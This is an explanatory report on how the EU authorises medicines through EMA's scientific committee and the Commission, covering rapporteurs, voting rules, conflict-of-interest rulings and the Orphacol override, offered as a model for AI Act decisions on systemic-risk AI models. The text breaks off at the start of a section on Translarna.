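# EU medicines authorisation as a model for layered decisions on AI capabilities

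## What are the two EU procedures, and why compare them?

No company may sell a medicine in the European Union (EU) until a public authority has authorised it. For most new and innovative medicines, that authority is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which acts on a scientific opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Since August 2025 the Commission has had a comparable task under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It decides whether a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, presents "systemic risk", in which case the company behind it must meet extra legal duties. The AI procedure has hardly any record yet, so anyone designing rules for dangerous AI capabilities has reason to study the medicines procedure, which has produced a long record of decisions over some thirty years.

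### Marketing authorisation and the centralised route

A marketing authorisation is the legal permission to sell a particular medicine for particular uses. To obtain one, a company submits a dossier of evidence on the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Much of that evidence comes from clinical trials, which usually run in three phases, according to EMA's *Authorisation of medicines*. The first phase tests the medicine in a few healthy volunteers or patients, the second looks for the right dose in a small group with the disease, and the third compares the medicine with other treatments in a larger group. National authorities, not EMA, approve the trials.

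The answer to an application usually contains more than a yes or no. Under Article 9 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), which governs the procedure today, a favourable scientific opinion comes with a draft summary of the medicine's characteristics, draft labelling and any restrictions on supply or use. The experts may also recommend that the company run further safety or efficacy studies once the medicine is on sale.

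Companies can bring a medicine to the EU market by two main routes. On the national route, a member state's own agency assesses and authorises the medicine, and other member states can recognise the result or take part in a joint assessment. Most generic and non-prescription medicines go this way, as did many medicines authorised before EMA existed. On the centralised route, one application leads to one authorisation, valid in every member state and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Both routes have the same data requirements.

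The centralised route is compulsory for some medicines. The European Commission's *Authorisation procedures* lists products of biotechnology, medicines for rare diseases, and newer active substances against AIDS, cancer, neurodegenerative disorders or diabetes. A trade guide, *What should you know about EU and US Drug Approval?*, adds gene, cell and tissue therapies and new substances for autoimmune and viral diseases. Other medicines may use the route if they contain a new active substance or are a significant innovation, or if an EU-wide authorisation would serve patients. The great majority of innovative medicines go through it.

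An EU authorisation lets a company sell its medicine throughout the EU, but it does not set the price. Each country decides what its health system will pay for, and EMA has no part in that decision. Patients in some member states may therefore be unable to get an authorised medicine.

RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the EU published a replacement for the 2004 Regulation on 3 December 2026, with entry into force on 23 December. Most of the new law applies only two years later, and companies work under the old rules until then. According to Infosalus' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, the time limit for the scientific assessment falls from 210 days to 180, and EMA keeps only two committees for human medicines. The final compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the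 authorisation and supervision* (2026), extends the compulsory list to any medicine with a new active substance.

### Who does what

The applicant is the company that wants to sell the medicine. It sends one application to EMA, pays a fee and answers the experts' questions.

EMA organises the assessment, but most of the expertise comes from the member states. Each state has a national competent authority, a government agency that regulates medicines. According to EUPATI's patient guide *Marketing authorisation*, experts from these agencies carry out the assessment in the centralised procedure. Two members of EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead national teams that assess the dossier independently of each other. The CHMP then adopts an opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the applicant spends answering questions.

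The Commission, not EMA, decides whether to authorise the medicine. It prepares a draft decision, sends it to the member states for scrutiny, and should adopt the final decision within 67 days of EMA's opinion. The opinion is not binding, but if the Commission departs from it, Article 10 of the 2004 Regulation requires it to attach a detailed explanation of its reasons. Agreeing takes less work, because the Commission can then refer to the documents that came with the opinion.

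Member states take part at two points. Their agencies supply the scientists who assess the medicine. Later, their governments send representatives to the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use, which examines the Commission's draft decision. A government could in principle object there to the scientific opinion, even if its own experts had helped to write it.

In the United States, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both assesses the evidence and makes the decision. It can consult outside advisory committees, but their recommendations are not binding.

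### Why member states vote on the Commission's drafts

National governments normally carry out EU law. Where a law needs uniform application across the EU, the legislature can give the Commission the power to adopt implementing acts, which are decisions that apply the law to particular cases or fill in its details. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, makes this power subject to control by the member states, which they exercise through committees of national representatives. The Commission chairs each committee, presents its draft at a meeting or in a written consultation, and must take the representatives' vote into account. An authorisation for a medicine is an implementing act, since a single Commission decision replaces 27 national ones.

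The committees vote by qualified majority. Approving a draft takes the votes of at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Requiring both keeps a few large countries, or a coalition of small ones, from deciding the vote alone. Rejecting a draft takes the same majority, so a divided committee may do neither, and the rules have to cover that case too. Drafts that run into trouble can go to an Appeal Committee, which is also made up of member-state representatives and votes by the same rule.

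### Why the agency advises and the Commission decides

The legal reason for the split comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let separate bodies run a financial scheme for scrap, and an Italian metal company, Meroni, challenged this before the Court of Justice (case 9/56). As Simoncini (2025) recounts in *Eroding Meroni*, the Court held that an EU institution could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", subject to judicial review and the delegating institution's full supervision. It could not delegate discretion wide enough to let the recipient make actual economic policy.

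The Court was concerned with responsibility. The treaties divide power among named institutions, and an institution that delegated its hard choices would upset that division and leave others to answer for them. A right to intervene was not enough to prevent this, and the Court rejected the scheme even though the High Authority had an observer with a veto on the boards of the scrap bodies. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that an administrative body of this sort could not adopt acts with the force of law.

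Deciding that a drug's benefits justify its harms takes judgement, so a medicines agency that made such decisions for the whole EU would have the kind of discretion that troubled the Court in *Meroni*. An agency that only gives opinions complies with *Meroni*, though Simoncini argues that this compliance is partly formal. EU agencies have gained influence through drafts, guidelines and recommendations that are not legally binding but that firms and national authorities find very hard to ignore.

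The Court loosened the doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had empowered another of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict short selling (selling shares one does not own in the hope that their price will fall) in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul the power, arguing that it gave ESMA political discretion. The Court refused, finding the powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), sets out the limits that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it. It also had to consult other bodies first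 and review its measures at least every three months.

So an agency may take binding decisions that involve some discretion, provided that the legislature has limited that discretion. Commentators differ on how far this goes. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) says the Court made *Meroni* more flexible and superseded *Romano*. Simoncini considers that part of the Court's reasoning underdeveloped, with no clear legal consequences.

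A later dispute pointed the other way. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, adopted a scheme to sell the Spanish bank Banco Popular for one euro. The Commission approved it less than an hour later, according to Simoncini. Shareholders and creditors who had lost their money argued that the agency had made the real decision and the Commission had only rubber-stamped it. The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled in 2022 that the SRB handled the technical side and the Commission the discretionary side. It also let people challenge the SRB's act directly in court.

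On appeal in 2024, the Court of Justice rejected that division. It held that the discretionary aspects of the scheme were "inextricably linked" to the technical ones, and that the SRB's part was a preparatory act that nobody could challenge separately from the Commission's endorsement. Simoncini sees two models of accountability here and no rule for choosing between them. In the 2014 model, an agency acts alone within strict legal limits, while in the 2024 model it shares its evaluations with the Commission and answers to it.

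EMA's position resembles the 2024 model, except that its opinions are not binding even in form. Whether the EU could lawfully give EMA the final decision on medicines is an open question. After 2014, a legislature could at least try, by writing narrow criteria and providing for review by the courts. The compromise text of the reform published in December 2026 instead keeps EMA's chief task as providing scientific opinions and leaves the Commission to grant authorisations.

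### The systemic-risk class in the AI Act

The AI Act singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model enters this class when it meets a condition that its provider must report, or when the Commission designates it, sometimes after a warning from a panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that do. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unlike a medicine, which cannot be sold without an authorisation, a model with systemic risk may be sold as long as its provider meets these duties.

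### The common problem

In both procedures, experts' technical findings have to become a binding decision that governments and firms accept. Assessors can report in how many patients a drug shrank tumours and in how many it damaged the liver. They can also judge whether the benefit justifies the damage, but that is partly a value judgement, on which a doctor, a patient and a health minister might reasonably disagree. Similarly, tests of an AI model may show which tasks it completes and how often, but people still have to decide how much of that ability counts as dangerous.

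The body that signs the act must also be able to defend it to those who lose by it, such as a company with years of investment at stake or a government that has to apply a decision it voted against. Scientists usually lack the authority to make the decision, and the Commission, which has it, relies on their knowledge. Layers are one way to combine that knowledge with authority, but each layer takes time and gives somebody an opportunity to change the answer.

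Speed is one of three tests of how well the medicines procedure handles that drawback. It is the time from the application to the binding decision, including clock stops, when the legal deadline does not run because the applicant is answering questions. Regulators often quote only the deadline, which makes the procedure look faster than it is.

Consistency is how often different bodies, such as EMA and a foreign regulator or two member states, reach the same result on the same evidence. If they often disagree, the outcome depends on which body did the assessment, and a firm has good grounds to contest it.

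The last test is override, meaning how often the binding decision departs from the scientific opinion. The Commission can ask the committee to look again at its opinion, which is called a return. A return does not count as an override, although it can put pressure on the experts. Override is the hardest of the three tests to interpret. A low rate might mean that the opinions are sound, or that the Commission signs whatever reaches it, as the shareholders of Banco Popular suspected. To tell which, one has to look at the cases where the Commission or the member states hesitated, and at the reasons they gave.

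## How do national assessors and the scientific committee reach an opinion on a medicine?

A company that wants an EU authorisation has to send EMA a letter of intent, with a planned submission date, about seven months before it applies. The CHMP then looks for two members to lead the assessment, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur. Most of the committee will see the evidence mainly through the reports that these two and their teams write, so the choice of leaders affects the rest of the assessment.

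### Choosing the rapporteurs

Committee members and the alternates who stand in for them volunteer for each application. The committee's chair picks from the volunteers after consulting the chairs of any other EMA committees involved. The European Medicines Agency (2026) states in its guidance for applicants that it does not consider the company's preferences.

The chair has to follow objective criteria when appointing rapporteurs. Most of the criteria in the European Medicines Agency's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025) concern the whole team, not only the member who leads it. The most important are the team's overall scientific and regulatory competence and the quality-assurance system of its national agency. Competence covers statistics, risk management and environmental toxicity as well as the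 medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Regulatory experience includes the ability to deliver assessment reports on time. Individual assessors' academic qualifications also count, as does direct work in the field, such as treating the disease or running clinical trials.

For a full application, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur come from different national delegations. Two members of the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which handles the safety of medicines once they are in use, lead a parallel assessment of the company's plan for managing risks. One of them comes from the CHMP rapporteur's delegation. The simpler application for a generic medicine usually has only one CHMP rapporteur, and in March 2025 EMA began a two-year pilot with a single rapporteur for some biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. For gene, cell and tissue therapies, the rapporteurs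 come from the specialised Committee for Advanced Therapies, and two CHMP members support them as coordinators.

The 2025 version of the criteria also addresses the risk that rapporteurs will review their own work. Long before it applies, a company can ask EMA for scientific advice on how to design its trials, and an expert from EMA's working party on scientific advice coordinates the answer. An expert who later became rapporteur would be judging evidence from a trial they had helped to design. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, examined these early contacts in a 2017 inquiry and made a recommendation. The revised criteria say that, in principle, neither of the two rapporteurs should have coordinated scientific advice on the same product. EMA allows an exception for one of them when nobody else has comparable expertise.

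### How the work spreads across countries

Under the 2004 Regulation, committee members must rely on the national agencies' resources. EMA pays for the work under a written contract with the rapporteur or the rapporteur's employer. A national agency therefore needs enough qualified staff before it can lead assessments and earn the fees.

The Regulation requires the committee to take account of the expertise in each member state when it appoints rapporteurs, but no country has a quota. The committee considers an even distribution of work only when choosing between teams of similar competence and availability. Experience in writing assessment reports is also a criterion, so agencies that already lead many assessments have an advantage over newcomers.

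Multinational teams are EMA's main answer to this imbalance. The agency "strongly" encourages rapporteurs to bring in assessors from other countries, to increase the network's capacity and competence. JD Supra's *EMA released new procedural guide* describes how a team forms. The lead member tells the committee's secretariat about the team when offering to take on the assessment. If the committee accepts, the lead agency and its partners formally agree on tasks, responsibilities and how to divide the fee, and the rapporteur then sends EMA the split. This lets a small agency assess part of a dossier without staffing the whole assessment.

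When the United Kingdom left the EU, the committee lost its British members, the British agency could no longer lead assessments, and the remaining agencies had to take over the medicines it had been responsible for.

Much of EMA's advice to companies concerns the assessors' time. If a dossier arrives several months late, the rapporteurs may struggle to provide the right expertise, and the committee may have to appoint new rapporteurs. EMA therefore asks companies to confirm the submission date two or three months ahead and charges an extra fee if it slips by more than 60 days. In practice, a rapporteurship belongs more to a national delegation than to a person, because when a committee member leaves mid-assessment, the successor or alternate normally takes over and keeps the same team.

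### From two reports to one list of questions

Once EMA has checked that the dossier is complete, the legal clock starts. The two teams each assess the same dossier and write a report with their preliminary conclusions and any concerns the company should address. After about 80 days, the reports go to all CHMP members. EMA also sends them to the company, with a warning that they do not represent the committee's position.

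How independent the two assessments are depends on the committee. The European Medicines Agency's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes two teams that prepare their reports independently. But the agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) lets the committee ask the co-rapporteur for either a separate full report or a critique of the rapporteur's report. A critique is a weaker check because its writer starts from someone else's reading of the data.

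The rapporteurs may also recommend an inspection of a factory or trial site. If the committee agrees, inspectors from the national agencies carry it out and report their findings in time for the second round of questions.

The other members then send written comments. Some of them are peer reviewers, whom the committee appoints at the same meeting as the rapporteurs. They judge the quality of the two reports and look especially at points where the rapporteurs disagreed. Shortly before the committee meets, the peer reviewers, the rapporteurs and EMA staff discuss the objections, usually by teleconference. The result is a single report that combines the two assessments, with a draft list of questions for the company. The company never sees the peer reviewers' comments.

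At day 120 the whole committee discusses this report, changes it where members disagree, and adopts the list of questions, its first common position on the medicine. The most serious questions are "major objections", which prevent a positive opinion until they are resolved. The clock then stops while the company prepares its answers. The company may meet the rapporteurs during this time to clarify what they want, but they will not tell it in advance whether its answers are good enough. The rapporteurs must keep minutes of these meetings. Other committee members should avoid contact with the company during the assessment and must report any that takes place.

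Patients and doctors can contribute before this point. In 2021 and 2022 EMA piloted early contact with patient organisations for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. It has since extended the scheme to other medicines and to organisations of healthcare professionals. EMA shares these organisations' contributions with the rapporteurs and the company.

EMA's own staff are closely involved in the scientific assessment but do not lead it. A product team keeps the procedure within its legal time limits, helps the rapporteurs write the lists of questions, and points out where an assessment departs from EMA's guidelines. It also prepares the committee's final assessment report.

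### Outstanding issues, oral explanations and outside experts

The clock restarts when the company submits its answers. From then on, the rapporteurs write joint reports on the answers instead of working separately, and the other members and PRAC comment on these reports as before. Having two independent readings therefore gives most of its protection in the first phase, before the two teams have to agree.

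At day 180 the committee usually adopts a second, shorter list of questions, the "list of outstanding issues", and the clock stops again. If major objections remain, the committee may invite the company to present its case directly in an oral explanation. The company can also request one. EMA holds these sessions remotely and in English, and the company may use them only to clarify the outstanding issues. The committee confirms the session once the rapporteurs have assessed the written answers, so a company that resolves the major objections in writing may not need to appear.

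The committee can also consult outside specialists. For some fields, EMA has standing scientific advisory groups. TOPRA's *Key steps and considerations of the EU centralised procedure* (2019), a training article from a professional body for regulatory staff, lists nine of these fields, including oncology, neurology, psychiatry and vaccines. For other subjects, EMA can assemble an ad hoc expert group, which may include patients. The committee sends the group specific questions, usually about how doctors would use the medicine in practice, and the group's chair reports the answers. The advice does not bind the committee, but it can carry weight because these experts are often the only people in the procedure who treat the disease every week. For the same reason, they have been at the centre of the disputes over conflicts of interest.

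In the last phase, the rapporteurs combine the company's answers, the outside advice and the members' comments into a final joint report. By day 210 the committee must adopt its opinion, along with the assessment report and the English text of the product information. That text tells doctors which patients the medicine is for and what harm it can do. National language experts, medical writers and a patient representative review it before the committee adopts it.

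### The test that a medicine has to pass

Under Article 12 of the 2004 Regulation, a medicine must be refused if the company has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, and the committee does not have to show that the medicine is dangerous. In practice, the committee asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it. The law sets no numerical threshold, so a rate of liver damage that is unacceptable in a cold remedy might be acceptable in a cancer drug.

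Weak evidence of benefit can be enough for a medicine to fail assessment, as with Hopveus, a sodium oxybate medicine for alcohol dependence. According to the NHS's *European CHMP confirms recommendation to refuse marketing authorisation for sodium oxybate (Hopveus)*, EMA found problems with the design and analysis of the company's studies that could have affected the results. The data did not establish that the medicine worked, and EMA concluded that its benefits did not outweigh its risks.

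The committee can recommend a conditional authorisation on less comprehensive data than usual, and the company must complete the data later. This route is mainly for patients without a satisfactory treatment. The committee can also recommend an ordinary authorisation on condition that the company runs further studies. EMA says these follow-up studies are not meant to encourage premature approval, but they give a hesitant committee an alternative to refusing a medicine or approving it unconditionally.

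### Who votes, and what happens when they disagree

Each member state appoints one member and one alternate for renewable three-year terms. The committee can add up to five co-opted members to fill gaps in its expertise. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also send members, who can join the discussion and record a position but cannot vote. The members elect a chair by secret ballot. The chair gives up their vote, and their country appoints a replacement. At full strength, 32 people can vote, 27 from the member states and five co-opted.

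Each committee member has one vote, whatever the size of their country. Population counts only later, when governments vote on the Commission's draft decision. Members are supposed to speak as scientists, not for their governments. Member states must not give them instructions that are incompatible with their tasks, and each national agency must monitor the independence of the evaluation. But members depend on those agencies for staff and resources, so their independence rests more on these duties than on organisational separation.

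The committee tries to reach a consensus and usually does. If it cannot, the opinion needs an absolute majority of all members entitled to vote, whether or not they are present. With 32 voters, that means 17 votes. The threshold was also 17 in 2019, before Brexit, when TOPRA counted up to 33 voting members.

A positive opinion needs 17 votes in favour from the 32 voters, however many take part, so it is harder to obtain than under a simple majority of those present. At least two-thirds of the voters, or 22, must be present or represented by another member. With only 22 taking part, six votes against would prevent a positive opinion. Members must vote yes or no unless they have a conflict of interest.

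If no absolute majority supports an authorisation, the opinion counts as negative, so a divided committee keeps a new medicine off the market. The same rule covers proposals to suspend or withdraw an existing authorisation. Read literally, it means that a divided committee leaves the medicine on sale. The rule preserves the status quo in both cases, which is the cautious outcome only when the medicine is new.

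Members who disagree with the majority must give their reasons in writing, and the committee attaches these to the opinion with the members' names. The opinion also records the position of any non-voting member from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, separately from the vote count. It goes to the Commission and to the member states' representatives on the Standing Committee, so a government whose expert dissented has the scientific argument for that dissent when it votes.

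The public has to wait longer, on a timetable set out in the European Medicines Agency's *Guide to information on human medicines evaluated by EMA* (2025). On the Friday after the committee's meeting, EMA publishes a short summary of a positive opinion, or a question-and-answer document explaining a negative one. It publishes the full assessment report, with any dissents, about two weeks after the Commission's decision, and the company's clinical study reports after about two months. EMA removes only commercially confidential information from the assessment report and anonymises the study reports to protect patients.

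A company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw its application at any time until the committee adopts the opinion. This avoids a formal refusal, but EMA still publishes the company's withdrawal letter, which gives its reasons. Within three months, EMA also publishes the last assessment report that the committee adopted, if there is one. Counting only negative opinions therefore misses some of the medicines that the committee was likely to reject.

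### Re-examination

A company that disagrees with an opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days, counted from the same date, to submit its detailed grounds. The committee then appoints a new rapporteur and, if there was a co-rapporteur the first time, a new co-rapporteur. They lead only the second assessment. If PRAC has to look at the risk plan again, it may keep its own rapporteur unless the refusal was based on risk management.

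The new rapporteurs review the company's grounds and the original dossier. They write separate reports and then a joint one, as in the first assessment, but they have 60 days in all, with no clock stops. The company may ask the committee to consult a scientific advisory group and may give another oral explanation. The committee then adopts its final opinion.

A re-examination covers only the points that the company raises, and the company cannot add new evidence. If the committee changes its mind, it has therefore judged the same data differently. BioPharma Dive reported one such reversal, in which the committee voted against Daybue, Acadia Pharmaceuticals' medicine for a rare brain disorder called Rett syndrome, and then recommended it after a different set of reviewers had examined the data. A later section discusses how often this happens, as a question about the system's consistency.

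The second examination is also only partly independent of the first. The rules require the committee to use its "best endeavours" to make it independent, but only the rapporteurs change. The same members vote again, including those who voted against the medicine and the two original rapporteurs, whose assessment the company is contesting. The new rapporteurs can persuade their colleagues, but no separate appeal body can overrule the committee on the science.

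A company can also contest part of a positive opinion if it obtained that opinion by narrowing its request, for example to a smaller range of patients, after the committee objected. It must have reserved its right to a re-examination when it submitted the change.

### Conflicts of interest: the Aplidin and Hopveus cases

EMA's policy on competing interests requires rapporteurs, members and outside experts to declare their interests, and EMA limits their part in discussions and votes accordingly. Participants update their declarations before each meeting. The European Medicines Agency (2025) recorded in the minutes of a February 2025 preparatory meeting that nobody had anything new to declare, and listed the restrictions that already applied.

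The clearest rule is that a person who works for a pharmaceutical company cannot, in principle, take part in EMA's work. Doctors and researchers who work in hospitals, run clinical trials and advise companies are harder cases, because the experience EMA wants from them may also compromise their impartiality. Two companies whose medicines EMA had rejected took this question to court.

The Spanish company PharmaMar developed Aplidin (plitidepsin) for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The CHMP gave a negative opinion, and the Commission refused authorisation in July 2018. In October 2020 the General Court annulled the refusal because the procedure had not excluded legitimate doubt about the experts' impartiality. Two of the experts worked at a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre. The centre met EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company, and the General Court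 treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company too.

Germany and Estonia appealed, and in June 2023 they won. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Court of Justice sets aside the assessment made by the General Court* (2023) explains, university hospitals devote themselves to care, teaching and research and do not market medicines. Excluding all their staff because of one centre would risk a shortage of experts, above all for rare diseases and advanced therapies. The legislature had asked EMA to reconcile the impartiality of its experts with the need for the best possible scientific advice, and the General Court had given too much weight to impartiality. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, so the refusal of Aplidin was still in dispute.

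The second case concerned Hopveus, whose developer, D&A Pharma, requested a re-examination after the first negative opinion and asked EMA to convene the scientific advisory group on psychiatry, according to Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-291/22 P of 14 March 2024* (2024), a summary from a Swiss law firm. The second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused the authorisation in July 2020. D&A Pharma challenged the refusal in court, arguing that experts EMA had consulted had conflicts of interest. The General Court dismissed the case, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal.

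Under the judgment, EMA must make sure that its experts have no conflict of interest, and it cannot require a company to prove that a particular committee member was biased, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). The Court called this "objective impartiality", which concerns the expert's position rather than their actual behaviour. Baker McKenzie's *Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that a mere overlap of functions in one CHMP member is enough to compromise the committee, and that a conflict on an expert panel is just as damaging. Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Clarifies Impartiality Requirements for Experts* (2024) reports that EMA had also broken its own procedural guidelines.

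The two judgments are compatible. Under Aplidin, an expert is not disqualified merely because one of their employer's units resembles a drug company, but under Hopveus the expert's own work may be disqualifying. A commentary on Lexis+, a legal research service, gives as examples a consultancy arrangement and the role of principal investigator in a trial, when the application concerns a potential rival to the medicine the expert has worked on. The commentary welcomes the Hopveus ruling as a reassurance for companies, which can rarely prove actual bias. It also expects the ruling to cause trouble for EMA in rare diseases, where there are few well-qualified experts and most of them advise companies or run their trials. In those fields, a strict reading would bring back the shortage of experts that the Court had warned about nine months earlier.

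On 28 June 2024 the European Commission, citing the Hopveus judgment, revoked its refusal of Aplidin and asked EMA to reassess the application from the point where the procedure had gone wrong. The Standing Committee supported this. PharmaMar said that an expert on the scientific advisory group had been involved in developing a rival product (The Pharma Letter, *Aplidin to be re-evaluated by the EMA*, 2024). The General Court then closed the pending case because there was nothing left to decide, and ordered the Commission to pay PharmaMar's costs (MedPath, *EC ordered to pay cost of PharmaMar vs EMA case*).

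The new procedure also ended without an authorisation for Aplidin, seven years after the Commission first refused it. The European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025) records that PharmaMar withdrew the application on 23 July 2025, during a re-examination. A re-examination takes place only when a company contests an opinion, so PharmaMar was evidently dissatisfied with the reassessment too.

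The Commission returned the committee's April 2020 opinion on Hopveus to the European Medicines Agency, whose *Hopveus* page says only that the agency is taking the steps necessary to implement the judgment. The judges did not decide in either case whether the medicine worked. They can annul a refusal because the wrong person sat on a panel, but the scientific question then goes back to the same committee.

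## How does the opinion become law, and how often is it overruled?

A CHMP opinion has no legal effect of its own, so when PharmaMar and D&A Pharma went to court over the experts EMA had consulted, they had to challenge the Commission's refusals to authorise their medicines. After the opinion, the Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it before it becomes binding. Either the Commission or the member states could in principle stop the scientists' recommendation from taking effect.

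### The draft decision

The Commission has 15 days from receiving a complete opinion to prepare a draft decision. Under European Commission (2005) guidance on the 2004 Regulation, its officials consider both the opinion and any relevant EU law. The Commission therefore adds a legal check to the scientific assessment. For example, it can check whether the company chose the right type of application, or whether a rival medicine still has a protected period on the market. The draft also circulates inside the Commission, since every decision must reflect the position of the whole institution.

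Article 10 requires the Commission to explain any departure from the opinion. It must send the explanation, with its draft decision, to the member states and the company, so the first to receive it are those best placed to challenge it.

If the Commission has doubts about an opinion but does not want to depart from it, it can return the opinion to the committee. The Regulation provides for this when a member state's written comments raise important new scientific or technical questions that the opinion did not address. The Commission has also asked for clarifications before showing the member states any draft. The same stages apply when the Commission renews, suspends or revokes an authorisation, so it can also return a recommendation to take a medicine off the market.

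### The member states' votes

EU law also calls the result of a member-state vote an "opinion". It is positive if a qualified majority supports the Commission's draft, negative if a qualified majority opposes it, and "no opinion" if neither side has enough votes. A government that votes against a draft refusal is therefore voting in the medicine's favour.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanies its annual report on these committees, sets out the consequences of each result. For medicines, these consequences are as follows.

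| Result of the vote | In the Standing Committee | In the Appeal Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for the draft | The Commission adopts it | The Commission adopts it |
| No qualified majority either way | The Commission must amend the draft and try again, or go to the Appeal Committee | The Commission may adopt it |
| Qualified majority against the draft | The Commission must amend the draft and try again, or go to the Appeal Committee | The Commission cannot adopt it |

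In many other fields, the Commission may adopt a draft straight after a deadlock in the first committee. It may not do this in some fields, including the protection of human health, or if the underlying law forbids it or a simple majority of the committee's members opposes the draft.

A deadlock is easier to produce than a majority for or against the draft. Since a draft needs the support of 15 governments, 13 that oppose it or abstain can deny it a majority, and so can a smaller group of at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. To stop the Commission for good, opponents need a qualified majority in the Appeal Committee. Without one, the decision returns to the Commission.

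Such disputes are rare, because most voting is done in writing and nobody objects. The Commission circulates the draft with a deadline, and a government that neither opposes it nor abstains by then counts as agreeing. In 2024, according to the same working document, the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use met three times and completed 415 written votes. All 415 went in favour of the Commission's draft, with no votes against, no deadlocks and no referrals to the Appeal Committee. The drafts cover much routine business as well as new medicines, and because silence counts as consent, the figure is better evidence that governments did not object than that they actively supported the drafts.

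### An override: Orphacol

The clearest known case of an override concerns Orphacol, a medicine for two rare liver disorders that can be fatal unless treated in the first weeks or months of life. Hospital pharmacies in France had long prepared its active substance, cholic acid, for patients. The French company Laboratoires CTRS therefore applied in October 2009 on the basis of "well-established use", which exempts a company from supplying its own trial results if the substance has had a recognised medical use in the EU for at least ten years.

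The General Court (2012) set out the dates in the first of two judgments on the case. The CHMP gave a positive opinion on 16 December 2010. After the Commission asked for clarifications, the committee adopted a revised positive opinion on 14 April 2011. On 7 July the Commission nevertheless sent the Standing Committee a draft refusal. It argued that CTRS had neither shown ten years of well-established use nor supplied comprehensive data on safety and efficacy, and that a company using this type of application could not excuse the gaps by pleading exceptional circumstances. It also considered that an authorisation would circumvent the EU's rules on medicines for children.

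The governments sided with the CHMP. The Standing Committee discussed the draft refusal in September without voting and rejected it by a qualified majority on 13 October 2011. The Commission took the same draft to the Appeal Committee, which also rejected it on 8 November.

The rules then barred the Commission from adopting the refusal, but the votes did not oblige it to grant the authorisation. In December the health commissioner told CTRS that the Commission could not authorise the medicine, for the reasons in the draft, or formally refuse it, because of the Appeal Committee's vote. Orphacol stayed off the market, and its maker had no decision it could easily contest.

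CTRS sued in January 2012, asking the General Court to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. France, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom joined on its side. The day before the hearing in April, the Commission told the Court that the Standing Committee would soon discuss a new draft refusal. The committee examined it on 8 May and deadlocked. On 22 May the Court told the parties that it would give judgment on 7 June, and on 25 May the Commission adopted the refusal.

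After the 2012 deadlock, the draft did not go back to the Appeal Committee, as one did after a deadlock on a medicine in 2025, apparently because medicines decisions still followed an older form of the committee procedure. The refusal replaced the position that CTRS had contested, which left the judges with little to decide. They closed the case in July 2012 but ordered the Commission to pay the company's costs, and pointed out how soon the refusal had followed the announcement of the judgment.

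CTRS then challenged the refusal itself, and the Court annulled it on 4 July 2013. *Laboratoires CTRS v Commission* (2015), the General Court's judgment in a later dispute, confirms the annulment. *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (2013), a note from the London barristers' set Brick Court Chambers, reports that the judges found for CTRS on all three substantive grounds, starting with the long-established use of cholic acid. The Commission authorised Orphacol on 12 September 2013, almost three years after the CHMP's first positive opinion.

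The Commission's motives remain disputed. Agence Europe's *Orphacol Court of Justice to rule in 2013* (2013) reports that the Commission invoked the precautionary principle because it considered the clinical studies too thin to guarantee safety. The article also mentions rumours, without offering evidence, of connections between the Commission and Asklepion Pharmaceuticals, an American company developing a competing medicine. A French member of the European Parliament put questions to the Commission about the case. Asklepion tried to join the first lawsuit on the Commission's side, but the General Court refused.

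Orphacol is an awkward example of political override, because the politicians who could vote sided with the scientists. The Commission also objected mainly on legal grounds. It held that CTRS had not met the conditions for this type of application, and did not claim to have found a danger that the CHMP had missed.

### A return: Translarna

Translarna (ataluren) is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the muscles, in patients with a particular kind of mutation. The Commission had granted it a conditional authorisation while its maker, PTC Therapeutics, collected more evidence on whether it worked. In September 2023 the CHMP recommended against renewing the authorisation. PTC asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its negative opinion in January 2024.

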